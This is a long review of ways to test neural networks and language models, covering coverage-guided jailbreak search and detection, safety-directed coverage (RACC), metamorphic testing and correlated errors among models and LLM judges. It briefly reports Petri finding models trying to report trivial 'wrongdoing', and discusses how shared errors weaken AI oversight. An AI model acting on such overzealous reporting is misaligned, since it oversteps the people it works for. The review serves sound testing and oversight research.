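Zhou and colleagues also used coverage to guide a search. GPT-4 rewrote five jailbreaks over five rounds, and after each round the researchers kept either the version that raised coverage most or, for comparison, a random one. By the fifth round, each method had generated 250 prompts, of which 32 succeeded with coverage guidance and 12 without. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and five starting prompts. Each round also builds on the prompt chosen in the last, so one lucky choice could lead to many successes.

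In another experiment, they trained a classifier to recognise jailbreaks from the number of active neurons in each part of the model. It was about 94 per cent accurate on average. On a separate set of ordinary questions, it wrongly flagged 5 to 18 per cent as jailbreaks, depending on the model. This is good evidence that activations contain information about jailbreaks, but the classifier had learned from 2,500 examples of them. Neuron coverage uses no such examples and counts every newly activated neuron equally.

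### Separating errors from novelty

Ren and colleagues ran the comparison missing from the earlier study. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered sets of the same size. Both sets contained similar small changes to letters or words, but only the changes in the second set made the model's answers wrong. In their example, a model still answers correctly when "How" becomes "Htow", but not when "medicine" becomes "medicwne".

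If coverage responds to errors, the second set should raise it much more than the first. The table shows the increase in percentage points for two of the measures. Most chatbots use decoder-only models, such as Llama-2. Encoder-only models, such as BERT, process text but don't generate it, and encoder-decoder models combine the two designs.

| Measure | Type of model | Harmless changes | Changes that caused errors |
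|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | Decoder-only | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | Encoder-only | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | Encoder-decoder | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Boundary coverage | Decoder-only | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Boundary coverage | Encoder-only | 19.3 | 19.8 |
| Boundary coverage | Encoder-decoder | 20.8 | 19.9 |

Nearly all of the increase came from adding new inputs of any kind. In their abstract, Ren and colleagues report the extra coverage from errors as 0.32 per cent. Their results section also gives 0.28 per cent, and the differences in their full table average about 0.23 percentage points. On any of these figures, a rise in coverage would give a tester almost no reason to think that the new inputs had exposed errors.

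The small difference is probably real, since it was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 comparisons where coverage had room to change. The main exception to the overall result is neuron coverage in decoder-only models, where errors added about twice as much coverage as harmless changes did. This might be worth following up because most current LLMs are decoder-only, but the gap was only 2.2 points, and it shrank to 0.5 points when the threshold was 0.5 instead of 0.75.

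Some measures had little room to increase. On BERT, the original texts already covered 100 per cent of neurons at a threshold of 0.25 and 99.9 per cent at 0.5. The original texts also reached 45 to 50 per cent of the boundary regions, although ordinary inputs should rarely push a neuron outside its normal range. The researchers probably recorded the normal ranges on too few texts to tell which activations were unusual.

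### Variety and guided search

Coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues adapted Yuan and colleagues' experiment on noisy images to text. They measured coverage on 5,000 different texts, on 5,000 near-copies of a small subset of those texts, and on a larger set of near-copies. They expected a good measure to score the original texts highest and the smaller set of near-copies lowest. The scores followed this order in 26 of 33 combinations of measure, setting and model on classification tasks, and in 18 of 22 on translation and summarising. Chance alone would produce this order about one time in six.

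Boundary coverage ranked the sets correctly for every model. NLC, which had done best on images, ranked them correctly for only one of the three classification models. A version of NLC whose score depends on the order of the tests ranked them correctly for two. A measure that works well on one kind of network may therefore do badly on another.

A similar experiment checked whether the measures scored 2,500 texts from one class lowest, 5,000 from one class higher, and 5,000 from two classes highest. They did so in 30 of 33 combinations. But a tester could often detect such large differences without looking at any neurons, by searching for near-copies or counting labels. Coverage would be more useful if it could detect subtler gaps in unlabelled text, which these experiments don't test.

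Ren and colleagues then used coverage to guide a fuzzer that replaced words with synonyms, changed tenses and repeated words. Each method generated 10,000 texts from 1,000 seeds.

| Guidance | Texts that caused errors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Neuron coverage alone made almost no difference. Using all three measures raised the share of errors from 15.89 to 20.45 per cent, which is the increase of 4.56 points given in the abstract. (The paper's introduction gives 3.35 per cent, which doesn't match these results.)

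That is 29 per cent more errors for the same number of texts, but the guidance took about 265 seconds of extra computing. At its usual number of errors per text, the unguided fuzzer would need about 2,870 more texts to find as many errors. It could get through those in 265 seconds if it generated and tested 11 texts a second. Ren and colleagues don't report the unguided fuzzer's running time, so their results don't show which method is more efficient. Some of the errors may also be false positives, because changing a tense can change the correct answer.

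The translation and summarising tests used BLEU, which scores a text by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference answer. BLEU fell by 7.11 per cent without guidance and 10.65 per cent with all three measures. A lower score doesn't necessarily mean a worse translation, since a good one can use different words from the reference.

Ren and colleagues found similar results for BERT, T5 and a Llama model, but these models are small and old by current standards. They date from 2018 to 2023 and have between 110 million and 7 billion parameters. The classification tasks were also narrow, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. The results are therefore weak evidence about much larger models that hold conversations and use software tools.

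### Coverage of harmful concepts

One response to these results is to stop treating all neurons as equally important. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, propose measuring coverage only along directions in a model's activations that relate to safety. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly across categories such as violence and harassment. This is the calibration set.
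2. Run the prompts through the model and record its hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next, at four middle layers.
3. Find the directions in which these hidden states vary most, using a standard method called principal component analysis, and keep the first 64.
4. Run the test prompts through the model and calculate how many of these directions they cover.

If h(x) is the hidden state for prompt x, μ is the average hidden state of the calibration prompts, and vⱼ is direction j, then the prompt's score in that direction is

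fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ),

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose that a hidden state has only three numbers, that a direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and that a prompt's hidden state differs from the average by (5, 5, 40). The score is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 + 0 × 40 = 7. In the simplest of RACC's six measures, a direction counts as covered if at least one prompt scores above 5, so this prompt covers it.

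The other five measures also resemble earlier ones. One divides each direction's scores into ten bins, and another counts pairs of directions that the same prompt activates. A third groups the calibration prompts into clusters and identifies test prompts that are unusually far from the nearest cluster.

Wei and colleagues tested three models with about 7 billion parameters on two collections of harmful prompts, SorryBench and ORBench. They added different kinds of prompts to a test suite and compared the average change in RACC's six measures with the average change in five neuron-level measures.

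| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | +0.76% | +21.56% | +2.68% | +43.26% |
| Reworded copies | +1.74% | +7.77% | +6.74% | +21.65% |
| More harmful prompts | +5.82% | +8.75% | +11.02% | +7.90% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.67% | +9.60% | +17.89% | +12.89% |

The average across the neuron-level measures rose most when the researchers added harmless prompts, which are of little use for testing whether a model refuses harmful requests. The large increases came from measures other than plain neuron coverage, which hardly rose because it was already at 99 or 100 per cent. Adding harmless prompts barely raised RACC.

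Ranking prompts by the coverage they add could save testers time. In one experiment, Wei and colleagues ranked batches of prompts this way and selected the top half. Half of the candidate prompts were useful, and the rest were harmless or reworded. On SorryBench, the score for useful prompts averaged 70 per cent with RACC's measures and 25 per cent with neuron-level measures. Random selection would score about 50 per cent, so the neuron-level measures did worse than chance on average.

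The evidence that RACC can identify prompts that cause failures is weaker. Successful jailbreaks raised its average more than other harmful prompts did, but on SorryBench the gap was only about two points. For the model Vicuna-7b, the two increases were 7.63 and 7.62 per cent. The comparison also has the same weakness as Zhou and colleagues', because successful jailbreaks may differ from other harmful prompts in their wording.

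### Failures outside the calibration set

RACC measures only differences along its chosen directions. In the three-number example, the last number differed from the average by 40, but it could have differed by 4,000 without changing the score. Ignoring such differences lets RACC filter out irrelevant prompts, but it can also cause it to miss a new kind of failure.

In an experiment that bears on this limit, Wei and colleagues divided ORBench's ten categories into five pairs and calibrated RACC on one pair at a time. They measured coverage for 100-prompt test suites, each drawn from two categories. RACC's average was 10 per cent lower than for suites from the calibrated pair when only one category matched, and 25 per cent lower when neither did.

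They present this as evidence that RACC measures the concepts it was calibrated on, which seems right. But it also means that tests of a harm missing from the calibration set raise RACC less, and those may be the tests a developer most needs. The drop was only a quarter, so the directions carry over to some extent to harms outside the set. However, all ten categories consist of harmful requests from the same collection, so tests for a different kind of failure could raise RACC much less.

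Anthropic's Petri, for example, found models trying to report "wrongdoing" as innocent as putting sugar in sweets. RACC would probably give that scenario little credit, because it contains no harmful request and RACC is designed to treat harmless prompts as worthless tests. A tester could add similar scenarios to the calibration set, but only after somebody had thought of this kind of failure.

RACC's directions may not represent harm very directly either. All the calibration prompts are harmful, so the analysis finds differences among harmful prompts, which may have more to do with their topics than with what makes them harmful. One of Wei and colleagues' examples fits this explanation. The prompt that added most to the measure for pairs of directions was a reasonable question about how the model protects user data from hackers.

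When the harm categories are known, RACC reflects how many of them a suite contains. In suites of 100 prompts, its average was 52 per cent higher with ten categories than with two, while the average for neuron-level measures was only 1 per cent higher. A tester with labelled prompts could count the categories directly, as in *Rainbow Teaming*'s grid, so RACC is likely to be most useful for large collections without labels.

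### Features learned from ordinary text

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to find directions without starting from a list of known harms. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder as a separate network that learns to rebuild an LLM's activations from a much longer list of numbers, called features, while using only a few of them at a time. Researchers train it on activations from a large amount of text, and can then interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. One feature might respond to legal language, for example, and another to expressions of doubt.

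A test suite's coverage could then be the share of features that at least one test activates. *Less is Enough* (2026) defines coverage in much this way, but uses it to generate varied data, not to find failures. It proves that its measure is exact "by construction", because it defines coverage directly in terms of the features. The proof doesn't show that the features include everything important to the model's behaviour. The measure also counts only features relevant to a chosen task, so somebody still has to decide what is relevant.

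It seems to be an open question whether this kind of coverage would help testers find failures in an LLM. A feature that no test has activated would be easier to interpret than an inactive neuron, and could suggest what to test next. But a failure might depend on an unusual combination of features that the tests have activated only separately, and a count of single features would not show that the combination was untested.

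It is also unclear whether any of these measures would work on the most capable models available. The largest model in the three studies of LLM coverage has 27 billion parameters, and Wei and colleagues say they don't know whether their results extend to much larger models. For closed models, generally only the developers have the activations needed to find out.

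## Can metamorphic testing expose failures in neural networks?

Metamorphic testing compares a model's outputs on related inputs, so the tester doesn't need to see the model's code paths or activations, and usually doesn't need to know the correct answers. It works even on a closed model that the tester can reach only through a website. The hard part is finding a relation that should hold between the outputs, because few rules about photographs or sentences are as exact as those for sine functions and database queries.

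### Rain, fog and stray laser points

Self-driving cars were an early target. Tian, Jana and colleagues (*DeepTest*, 2017) tested three neural networks that had come second, third and sixth in a competition held by Udacity, an online school. Each network calculated a steering angle from camera images of the road. They used Photoshop to add rain or fog to the images, and other software to blur, brighten, shift or rotate them. They used neuron coverage to help choose some combinations of these changes. If the change is small, the car should steer much as it did before.

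Requiring exactly the same angle would produce many false positives, because a car can safely steer a little more or a little less. Tian and colleagues therefore reported an error only if an altered image broke the rule

(human's angle − network's angle)² ≤ λ × (network's mean squared error on the original images),

where the human's angle is the label that came with the original image, and λ sets how much error to allow. They mostly used λ = 5. For example, the runner-up, a network called Rambo, had a mean squared error of 0.05 on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees. The limit is then 0.25, so Rambo could be wrong by up to half the scale, or 12.5 degrees, before the test reported anything. This rule also gives up part of the advantage of metamorphic testing, since it needs a labelled angle for every original image, though not for the altered ones.

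DeepTest reported 6,339 errors, of which 4,448 involved fog and 741 involved rain. The Rambo network produced 4,112 of them in fog, so nearly two thirds of the total may reflect one weakness in one network. Tian and colleagues checked the reports by hand and judged 130, about 2 per cent, to be false positives, but acknowledged that such judgements are subjective. The total depends heavily on λ. Fog produced 9,018 errors with λ = 1 and 2,801 with λ = 10.

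Zhou and Sun (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars*, found a relation that is easier to defend. They tested Apollo, self-driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, which detects obstacles with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. They added random laser points outside the area where the car could drive, and checked whether Apollo still detected the obstacles inside it. Points outside that area should never make Apollo miss a pedestrian inside it, but Zhou and Sun found that the added points could make it miss obstacles in the roadway. Nobody had to label the obstacles in advance, and the test needed no tolerance like λ, because every obstacle that was there before the change was still there afterwards.

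### From a source text to a verdict

Language offers many more possible relations. For *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 different relations from the 44 papers that defined any. Most require the output to stay the same after a change to the input, such as a paraphrase, a typing mistake or an added irrelevant sentence. The next most common kind requires the output to change, for example after someone adds "not" to a sentence.

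They built 36 of these relations into a tool called LLMorph. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *LLMORPH*, give an example using OpenAI's GPT-4o and the relation that extra spaces should not change an answer:

1. The source text is "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque", followed by the question "What geological features formed by glaciers?"
2. LLMorph inserts spaces at random places in the text.
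3. It sends both versions to the model with the same instructions, which are to answer only from the passage and to reply "unknown" if the passage doesn't contain the answer.
4. GPT-4o answers "unknown" to the original and "cirque" to the version with extra spaces.
5. LLMorph compares the answers, finds that they differ, and reports a violation.

The spaces don't change what the passage means, so at least one answer must be wrong, but the test doesn't show which. Cho and colleagues consider "unknown" correct because the passage describes a cirque as the place where a glacier forms. Glaciers do carve cirques, but the instructions required an answer based only on the passage. Working out the right answer by hand takes some thought even in this small case, whereas LLMorph only had to compare two short answers to detect an error.

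The main study ran 561,267 tests of this kind on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, models from 2023 and 2024. The tests covered four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, scoring how positive a text is, and naming the relationship between two people or things in a text. On average, the models' outputs violated the expected relation in 18 per cent of tests. The rate ranged from 14 per cent for GPT-4 to 21 per cent for Hermes 2.

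Failure rates for single relations ranged from practically zero to 80 per cent. The highest came from swapping two people or things in a one-way relationship. For example, if a model describes Ann as Bob's mother, it should describe Bob as Ann's child when the tester swaps the names. The lowest came from checking that when one sentence implies a second and the second implies a third, the model doesn't say the first contradicts the third. This check is very easy to pass, because a model can miss the implication and still not call it a contradiction. The failure rate therefore depends on how demanding the relations are as well as on how good the model is. This means the 18 per cent figure doesn't estimate how often these models are wrong.

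### Why language produces false positives

Cho and colleagues checked a sample of violations by hand to find out how many were real failures. Three of the researchers divided up the sample, which had up to three violations from every combination of relation, task and model. Of the 967 they checked (937 according to the paper's introduction), about 62 per cent were real failures. The share among all violations could be higher or lower, because they took at most three from each combination, however many it had. The share of false positives ranged from 0 to 70 per cent, depending on the relation and task.

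The most common cause was a change that altered the text too much or too little. In one test, a program that imitates spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile, which a careful human might not understand either. LLMorph used an LLM, Hermes 2, for harder changes such as paraphrasing, and the researchers did not formally check how well it preserved the meaning. A change that works for one task can also be wrong for another. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" doesn't affect the answer to a question about buildings, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may rightly raise its score.

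Comparing the outputs caused further mistakes. Two answers can use different words and mean the same thing, so LLMorph used another neural network to score their similarity. A score of at least 0.8 counted as the same and a score of 0.4 or less as different. The researchers chose these limits because they kept 75 per cent of the real failures in a trial, and accepted missing the rest to reduce false alarms. Many false alarms remained. In question answering, 31 per cent of them arose because the comparison failed to match "unknown" with an equivalent reply. In naming relationships, 24 per cent arose because several answers were correct. Charles II, for example, was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

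Repeating the tests didn't separate real failures from false ones. Cho and colleagues reran the tests behind 99,099 reported violations until each test had run ten times. Only 28 per cent failed every time, and 62 per cent failed at least six times. They conclude that randomness isn't a major concern, but more than a third failed in half the runs or fewer. Among the violations they had checked by hand, 21 per cent of the real failures and 23 per cent of the false positives failed all ten times. The figure was 46 per cent for false positives caused by a bad change to the text, which makes sense because the model receives the same garbled question in every run.

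Earlier studies of translation software and other language programs had false-positive rates of up to 57 per cent, so the problem isn't specific to LLMs. Testers can reduce false positives by choosing relations whose outputs are easy to compare. The task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another has only three possible answers, and none of its false positives came from comparing outputs.

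### Questions that nobody can answer

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies metamorphic relations to tasks where people can't supply the right answer even with plenty of time. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any human, scores a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. No grandmaster can reliably tell whether a particular score is right. But a beginner can see that turning the board shouldn't change the score if there are no pawns and neither player can castle, because only pawn moves and castling depend on direction.

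Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 such positions and compared Leela's scores before and after rotating and mirroring the board. The scores differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6 per cent of positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent, or about 180 positions. They also played the move that Leela recommended, which should hardly change the score if that move is really the best. In one position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68 per cent to 0 after the recommended move, which allowed White to force checkmate.

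Because these failures are rare, the researchers also searched for them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines the positions with the largest inconsistencies. In three runs, between 0.08 and 0.2 per cent of the positions it tried had a difference above 0.75, compared with 0.01 per cent for random search. This resembles coverage-guided fuzzing, but it uses the size of the violation as feedback instead of coverage. Testers can do the same whenever they can measure a violation as a number.

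They then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast future events and checked whether the forecasts obeyed the rules of probability. The table shows the share of strong violations for each check.

| What should hold | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite have probabilities that add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Sports records and running totals change in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
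| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule requires that

P(A if B) × P(B) = P(B if A) × P(A),

because both sides are the probability that A and B both happen. Suppose a model gives B a 40 per cent chance, and gives A a 60 per cent chance if B happens. The chance of both is then 24 per cent. If the model also gives A a 50 per cent chance, and B a 30 per cent chance if A happens, the chance of both is 15 per cent. At least one of the four forecasts must be wrong. The last row of the table isn't directly comparable with the first, because Fluri and colleagues counted a gap of more than 0.04 as strong for Bayes' rule but required more than 0.2 for opposites. The comparison between the two models is fair, though, and GPT-4 improved much less on Bayes' rule than on the simpler checks.

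Their legal tests relied on weaker assumptions about what is correct. A longer criminal record shouldn't help someone get bail, even though people may disagree about who should get it. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the records of 1,560 real suspects, along with versions in which the crimes were more or less serious. For 78 suspects, or 5 per cent, the model refused bail but would have granted it to the same person with a worse record.

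They also tested a smaller model that decides whether a case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed the model's decision, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily reversed half of its findings of no violation. Identifying that fact required access to the model's internals. Testers can check a relation without such access, but having it may help them find inputs that violate the relation.

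### Does inconsistency predict wrong answers?

A model can be consistent but useless. For example, a model that answered "50 per cent" to every question about a probability would pass the checks on opposites, rewording and Bayes' rule. If models that contradicted themselves also tended to be wrong, testers could use violations to decide which answers to distrust. Fluri and colleagues couldn't check whether this was true of their forecasts because the events hadn't happened yet.

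In the LLMorph study, Cho and colleagues tested language tasks on texts for which people had already supplied the right answers, so we can check whether a failed relation indicates a wrong answer. They published the share of tests for each combination of relation (held or failed) and original answer (right or wrong). The percentages below are calculated from those shares.

| Task | Original answer wrong when the relation held | Original answer wrong when the relation failed |
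|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage | 24% | 25% |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 28% | 32% |
| Scoring how positive a text is | 18% | 19% |
| Naming a relationship | 86% | 88% |

Within each task, violations were almost no help in predicting whether the original answer was wrong. The published shares are rounded, so a difference of a few points means little. Violations look like a more useful warning when all four tasks are combined, where the figures are about 34 and 48 per cent, but mostly because naming relationships produced both the most violations and the most wrong answers. The 86 per cent error rate for that task is probably too high, because its labels often list only one of several correct answers.

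The violations are still useful. If a model answers a question correctly and then fails when someone adds a few spaces, it has a real weakness that ordinary testing on the original texts would miss. In about 11 per cent of all tests, the original answer was right and the relation failed, but in about 27 per cent, the original answer was wrong and the relation held. The relations therefore missed nearly three quarters of the wrong original answers, usually because the model made much the same mistake both times. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit in tests for false claims, where a model will pass if it confidently repeats a falsehood however the tester words the question.

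These results come from small changes to short texts and may not apply to forecasts or to relations that connect quite different questions. Two questions linked by Bayes' rule require more separate reasoning than two wordings of one question, so a model may be less likely to make matching mistakes on both. This would fit the earlier finding that metamorphic tests of ordinary programs work better when the two runs differ more.

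### Agents, and relations that LLMs propose

Zheng and colleagues, including T.Y. Chen, a co-inventor of metamorphic testing, reviewed 93 studies that combine the method with LLMs. Most of this work still compares single answers. That isn't enough to test an agent, which uses an LLM to carry out a task in several steps with software tools. For example, if a tester rewords a request to book the cheapest flight to Rome on Friday, the agent's messages may change completely without anything being wrong, so the tester needs to check which flight it books.

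The ReliabilityBench benchmark compares the state in which an agent leaves the system it was working on. Another method, NoD-DGMT, tests for inefficient plans by changing a simulated robot's surroundings. It reports a violation if the robot then finds a more efficient plan than the one it used before. AgentAssay allows "inconclusive" as a third verdict, alongside pass and fail, because an agent's behaviour can vary between runs.

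Zheng and colleagues consider the work on agents fragmented and insufficient. They point out that when several agents work together, a slight change to one agent's instructions can affect the others. This makes it hard to decide what should have stayed the same, and without that decision there is no metamorphic relation to test.

LLMs can also help write the relations. Luu and others asked ChatGPT to propose some for nine systems, and got correct ones along with many that were vague, unjustified or wrong. In a larger trial on 37 systems, Zhang and others found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 proposed valid relations that human testers had overlooked, but also plausible ones that were incorrect. Zheng and colleagues report their best result with SVPrompt-MR, in which the LLM checks its own proposals and experts then correct them. For a program used in thermal-hydraulic safety design, this method produced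 all 44 relations that experts had identified and 24 more.

Proposed relations are only useful if someone can tell which are valid. A tester can apply a wrong relation to a million inputs as easily as a right one, but would then have to sort through an enormous number of false positives. Zheng and colleagues warn that testers may spend the effort they save on writing relations on checking them instead.

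A longer list of relations also doesn't show how much of a model's behaviour the tests have examined. Of the 191 relations in the catalogue, 32 are for scoring how positive a text is, more than for any other task, but 20 of those come from a single paper. Cho and colleagues also left out papers that tested only for bias. The catalogue therefore reflects what researchers have chosen to study, and there is no equivalent of a code coverage report to show which relations are missing.

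### After a violation

When a test fails in ordinary software, a programmer can start looking for the cause by tracing the faulty run through the code. Terragni notes that the cause of an LLM's failure may lie in billions of weights, which the model's developer trained on data the tester has never seen. A company that uses the model can change its instructions or filter its answers, but this may only hide the failure without fixing its cause.

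Fluri and colleagues also tried telling GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question first and answer both together. Strong violations of the rule about opposites fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but violations of the rule about rewording rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent, and those of Bayes' rule from 58.8 to 68.6 per cent. The increases may be partly due to chance, since there were only 104 sets of reworded questions and 51 sets for Bayes' rule. Still, there was no sign that reducing one inconsistency had made the model more consistent in general.

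Retraining seemed to work better for Tian and colleagues. They retrained one driving network with about two thirds of their rainy and foggy images, then tested it on the rest. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain, and it did slightly better on the original images too. However, the images came from one recording and were split at random. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so some test images probably had near-copies in the training set. Apart from the original images, they tested only rain and fog, the two conditions they had added to the training data.

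Terragni suggests that a team can run the same metamorphic tests whenever it changes the model or its instructions, and watch whether the failure rate rises or falls. This doesn't require finding the cause of the failures. If false positives stay roughly constant between versions, a sudden rise in the failure rate is a reason to look more closely, even if a large share of the reports are wrong.

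## Does disagreement between models reveal their errors?

Like metamorphic testing, differential testing misses any mistake that affects both outputs in the same way, so DeepXplore can't find a mistake that all its networks share. Comparing systems therefore reveals less the more often they make the same mistakes.

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, meaning that an error by one doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong, both will be wrong on about 10 questions. They will disagree on the other 90 or so questions that each gets wrong, so comparing their answers exposes at least about nine tenths of each model's errors. If they instead give matching wrong answers to 50 questions, the comparison exposes only half of each model's errors.

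In general, the share of model A's errors that a comparison with model B misses is

P(B is wrong if A is wrong) × P(both give the same wrong answer if both are wrong).

Many studies measure either whether models fail on the same questions or whether they give the same wrong answers, but not both. This can mislead a tester, because two models that fail on the same questions will still disagree if their wrong answers differ.

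### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming for ordinary software, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and takes a majority vote. Some engineers also proposed using two versions for differential testing and assuming that the output is right whenever they agree. Both uses rely on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

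Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, with instructions not to discuss the work. Each program had to process radar data and output 241 yes-or-no results, including the final decision on whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran each one on a million more and compared its results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

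Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 tests, when only about 127 such tests would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Some pairs of programs shared far more failures than others. One program failed 323 tests, and a program from the other university failed all of them too. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one. Many other pairs shared no failures, so the value of a comparison can depend heavily on which two systems the tester chooses.

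The shared mistakes were often subtle. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. A programmer can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do, but more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times, including all 37 times that another one failed.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote and answer them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics argued that the experiment's student programmers had worked too casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own study of six versions in six programming languages, in which identical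 faults were rare.

Knight and Leveson replied that the critics' study had not tested whether the versions failed on the same inputs. They added that a NASA team, which included one of the critics, had since studied 20 programs developed by a method close to the critics' own and rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. If this one-sided account is accurate, the NASA result largely answers the complaint about casual programming. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded from a formal model that minor changes to the development process would do little to prevent shared failures.

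One objection is that Knight and Leveson counted two programs as failing together even if their wrong outputs differed. That makes sense for a voting system, which needs a majority to keep working, but a tester would still notice that the outputs differed. The 1,255 joint failures therefore probably overstate how many failures a comparison would miss.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

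Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that interest in N-version programming has revived because LLMs make it easy to write many versions of a program. But LLMs share many errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues analysed the answers of 71 models to one set of multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on the first set and 42 per cent on the second. Choosing among the wrong options at random would give 33 and 13 per cent. These random rates are easy to exceed, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

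When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company, but models from different companies could also share errors. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for whether the models came from the same company.

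Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this trend directly. Accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers corrected for the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

In the example with 50 shared errors, both models are right on 850 questions and give the same wrong answer to 50, so observed agreement is 0.90. With four options per question, two independent models would agree on 0.9² + 0.1²/3, or about 0.81. The similarity is therefore about 0.46. (The researchers' full version also takes account of how much probability each model gives to each option.)

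Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the rise, and its cause is still unclear.

Much newer models show a similar pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked LLMs to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At an error rate of 8 per cent, this means that when one judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 60 per cent of the time. Because there were only two options, judges that were both wrong must have chosen the same one. Comparing two such judges would therefore expose only about 40 per cent of each judge's errors, instead of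 92 per cent if they were independent.

Mistakes in the reference answers could explain part of this. Suppose 3 per cent of the reference answers are wrong, and two judges err independently, each on 5 per cent of questions. When a reference answer is wrong, both judges will usually be right and both will be marked wrong. Across all questions, they will therefore seem to err together about five times as often as chance would predict. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the reference answers hardly changed the correlation among ten weaker judges, but such mistakes matter more for judges that make few errors of their own. Mistakes in the reference answers could also exaggerate the trend for more accurate models to make more similar errors.

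A weaker model can be more useful for exposing a strong model's errors than another strong model, but it leaves more disagreements to check. The six strongest judges in the study averaged 89 per cent accuracy and five weaker ones averaged 66 per cent, with little correlation between the two groups' errors. On these figures, a strong and a weak judge would disagree on about 350 of 1,000 questions. Those disagreements would include about 60 of the strong judge's 110 errors, so a person would have to check roughly six disagreements to find each of these errors.

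### Mistakes that every model makes

Adding more models makes it less likely that all of them will give the same wrong answer. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed on 160 of more than 12,000 questions, but they all gave the same wrong answer to only one of those. But a tester who investigated every question where any of the 37 models disagreed would spend most of their time on the weakest models' mistakes.

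A majority vote reduces that work but loses much of the benefit. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so on nearly every question some model disagreed with any wrong answer. That disagreement could reveal an error, but voting often failed to pick the right answer.

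Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models in a group fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 per cent) that all 67 models failed. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 per cent. Seventeen problems is a small number, and the models may have given different wrong answers, in which case comparing their answers would still reveal an error.

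Shared training data could plausibly cause all models to fail in the same way. Developers train on much of the same public text, and if that text often repeats a false claim, many models may learn it. Those models will then agree with one another, so running more tests or adding more models trained on similar text won't expose the mistake.

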